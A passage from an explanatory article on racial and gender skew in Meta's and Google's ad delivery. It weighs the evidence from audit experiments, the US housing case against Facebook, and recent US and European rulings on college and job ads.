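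The paper doesn't mention a pre-registration. This hardly weakens the race result, since nobody could easily get 18 out of 18 by choosing favourable analyses. It matters more for the levelling-down and job-label findings, because readers can't tell whether the researchers chose the hair-product ad for those analyses before seeing its results.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler way to balance an audience. They divided a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of one $20 campaign that used VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group and cost less per person.

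This is good evidence that fairer delivery can cost less than it does under VRS. It is weaker evidence that splitting the budget is fairer, because the paper reports reach and cost for these campaigns but not variance. Spending the same amount on each group doesn't guarantee equal audiences. If reaching a woman costs 2 cents and a man 1 cent, $10 for each group reaches 500 women and 1,000 men. Reaching equal numbers with the same $20 would require about $13.33 for women and $6.67 for men, and the advertiser would have to learn the prices first.

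Most advertisers couldn't split their budgets by race or gender themselves, because they don't know their customers' race and Meta bans gender targeting for housing, job and credit ads. The researchers suggest that Meta could split the budget for them, using the race estimates it already makes for VRS.

Splitting a campaign by gender can also leave people out. On Google, separate campaigns for users labelled male and users labelled female miss everyone whose gender Google hasn't inferred. Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that includes these users and tested it in early 2025 on a state agency's ads for small-business support. The split reduced the skew toward men they had found in the original campaign, and they describe it as a compromise between the higher cost of finer targeting and the skew that results from ignoring gender.

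Similarly, when Meta calculates gender variance for VRS, it leaves out impressions from users whose gender is unknown, so an ad could miss these users entirely without affecting its score.

### How the US housing case used outside experiments

The US housing department filed its complaint against Facebook in August 2018, after journalists and civil rights groups showed that the company approved housing ads that excluded people by race, religion or family status. The academic studies came in 2019 and helped with the part of the lawsuit about ad delivery, which targeting tests could not address.

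Besides the test of the similar-customers tool, the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint cites unnamed researchers who ran housing ads that were identical except for the picture, which showed either a Black or a white family. The ad with the Black family was less likely to reach white users.

The government then ran its own experiment. It randomly selected real ads for houses in two neighbouring towns near New York City, one over 60% African American and the other over 90% white. It placed more than 150 ads, aimed at equal numbers of Black and white people who lived near the towns and were similar in age, sex and income. Across more than 80,000 deliveries, Facebook steered ads for homes in the mostly white town toward white users and ads for homes in the mostly Black town toward Black users.

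This design was strong because random selection kept the government from picking the most lopsided ads, and matching people on income made it harder to attribute the steering to house prices. But the complaint calls the steering "substantial and highly statistically significant" without giving the size of the gap or any counts, so an outsider can't recalculate the result. The complaint also doesn't mention a registered plan.

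The government also had evidence that no outside experiment could supply. It alleged that Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that its delivery software used race and sex as variables, and that employees knew removing such variables from the similar-customers tool wouldn't stop the skew. This evidence bears on the lawsuit's claim of intentional discrimination, which depends heavily on what the company knew and chose to do. The lawsuit also claimed disparate impact, which starts from unequal outcomes that a delivery experiment can measure directly. The company can still argue that a legitimate business need justifies those outcomes. The dispute may then depend on whether a less discriminatory method would have met that need, and the budget-splitting experiment could be useful evidence on that question.

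Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice settled the case, so no court decided these claims. Meta denied liability, and the settlement contains no finding against it. The department's page on the case lists the civil penalty as $115,054, the maximum at the time. Meta's advertising business earned about that much every 32 seconds in 2021, so VRS mattered far more than the penalty.

### College ads and job ads

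In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in a Washington, DC, court over how it delivers college ads. The suit relies on the 2024 audit that found racial skew in the delivery of for-profit college ads. Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, but in July 2025 a judge allowed it to continue. At that stage a US court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling didn't test the audit.

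If the case goes to trial, experts for both sides can recheck the audit's statistics using its public delivery data. Meta could also ask how many pairs of colleges the researchers tried before choosing the ones they published, and the researchers did not register a plan that would answer that question.

European equality bodies have gone further and reached conclusions about Meta's conduct. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on February 18, 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a women's rights organisation, had requested the opinion with Global Witness, the campaign group that had tested real job ads on Facebook (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). In the institute's view, Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by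 showing "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion later in 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's organisations. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and asked for a report on the measures within three months. Meta said it disagreed. When Global Witness published its tests in 2023, Meta had pointed to its limits on how advertisers target job ads. Those limits don't address a complaint about delivery, because Global Witness hadn't targeted either sex.

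Neither European decision is legally binding, but both show how much an outside experiment can achieve where the law shifts the burden of proof. Under EU rules on sex discrimination at work, someone who complains must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. A campaign group with an ad account can supply such facts, and the company that holds the records then has to explain them.
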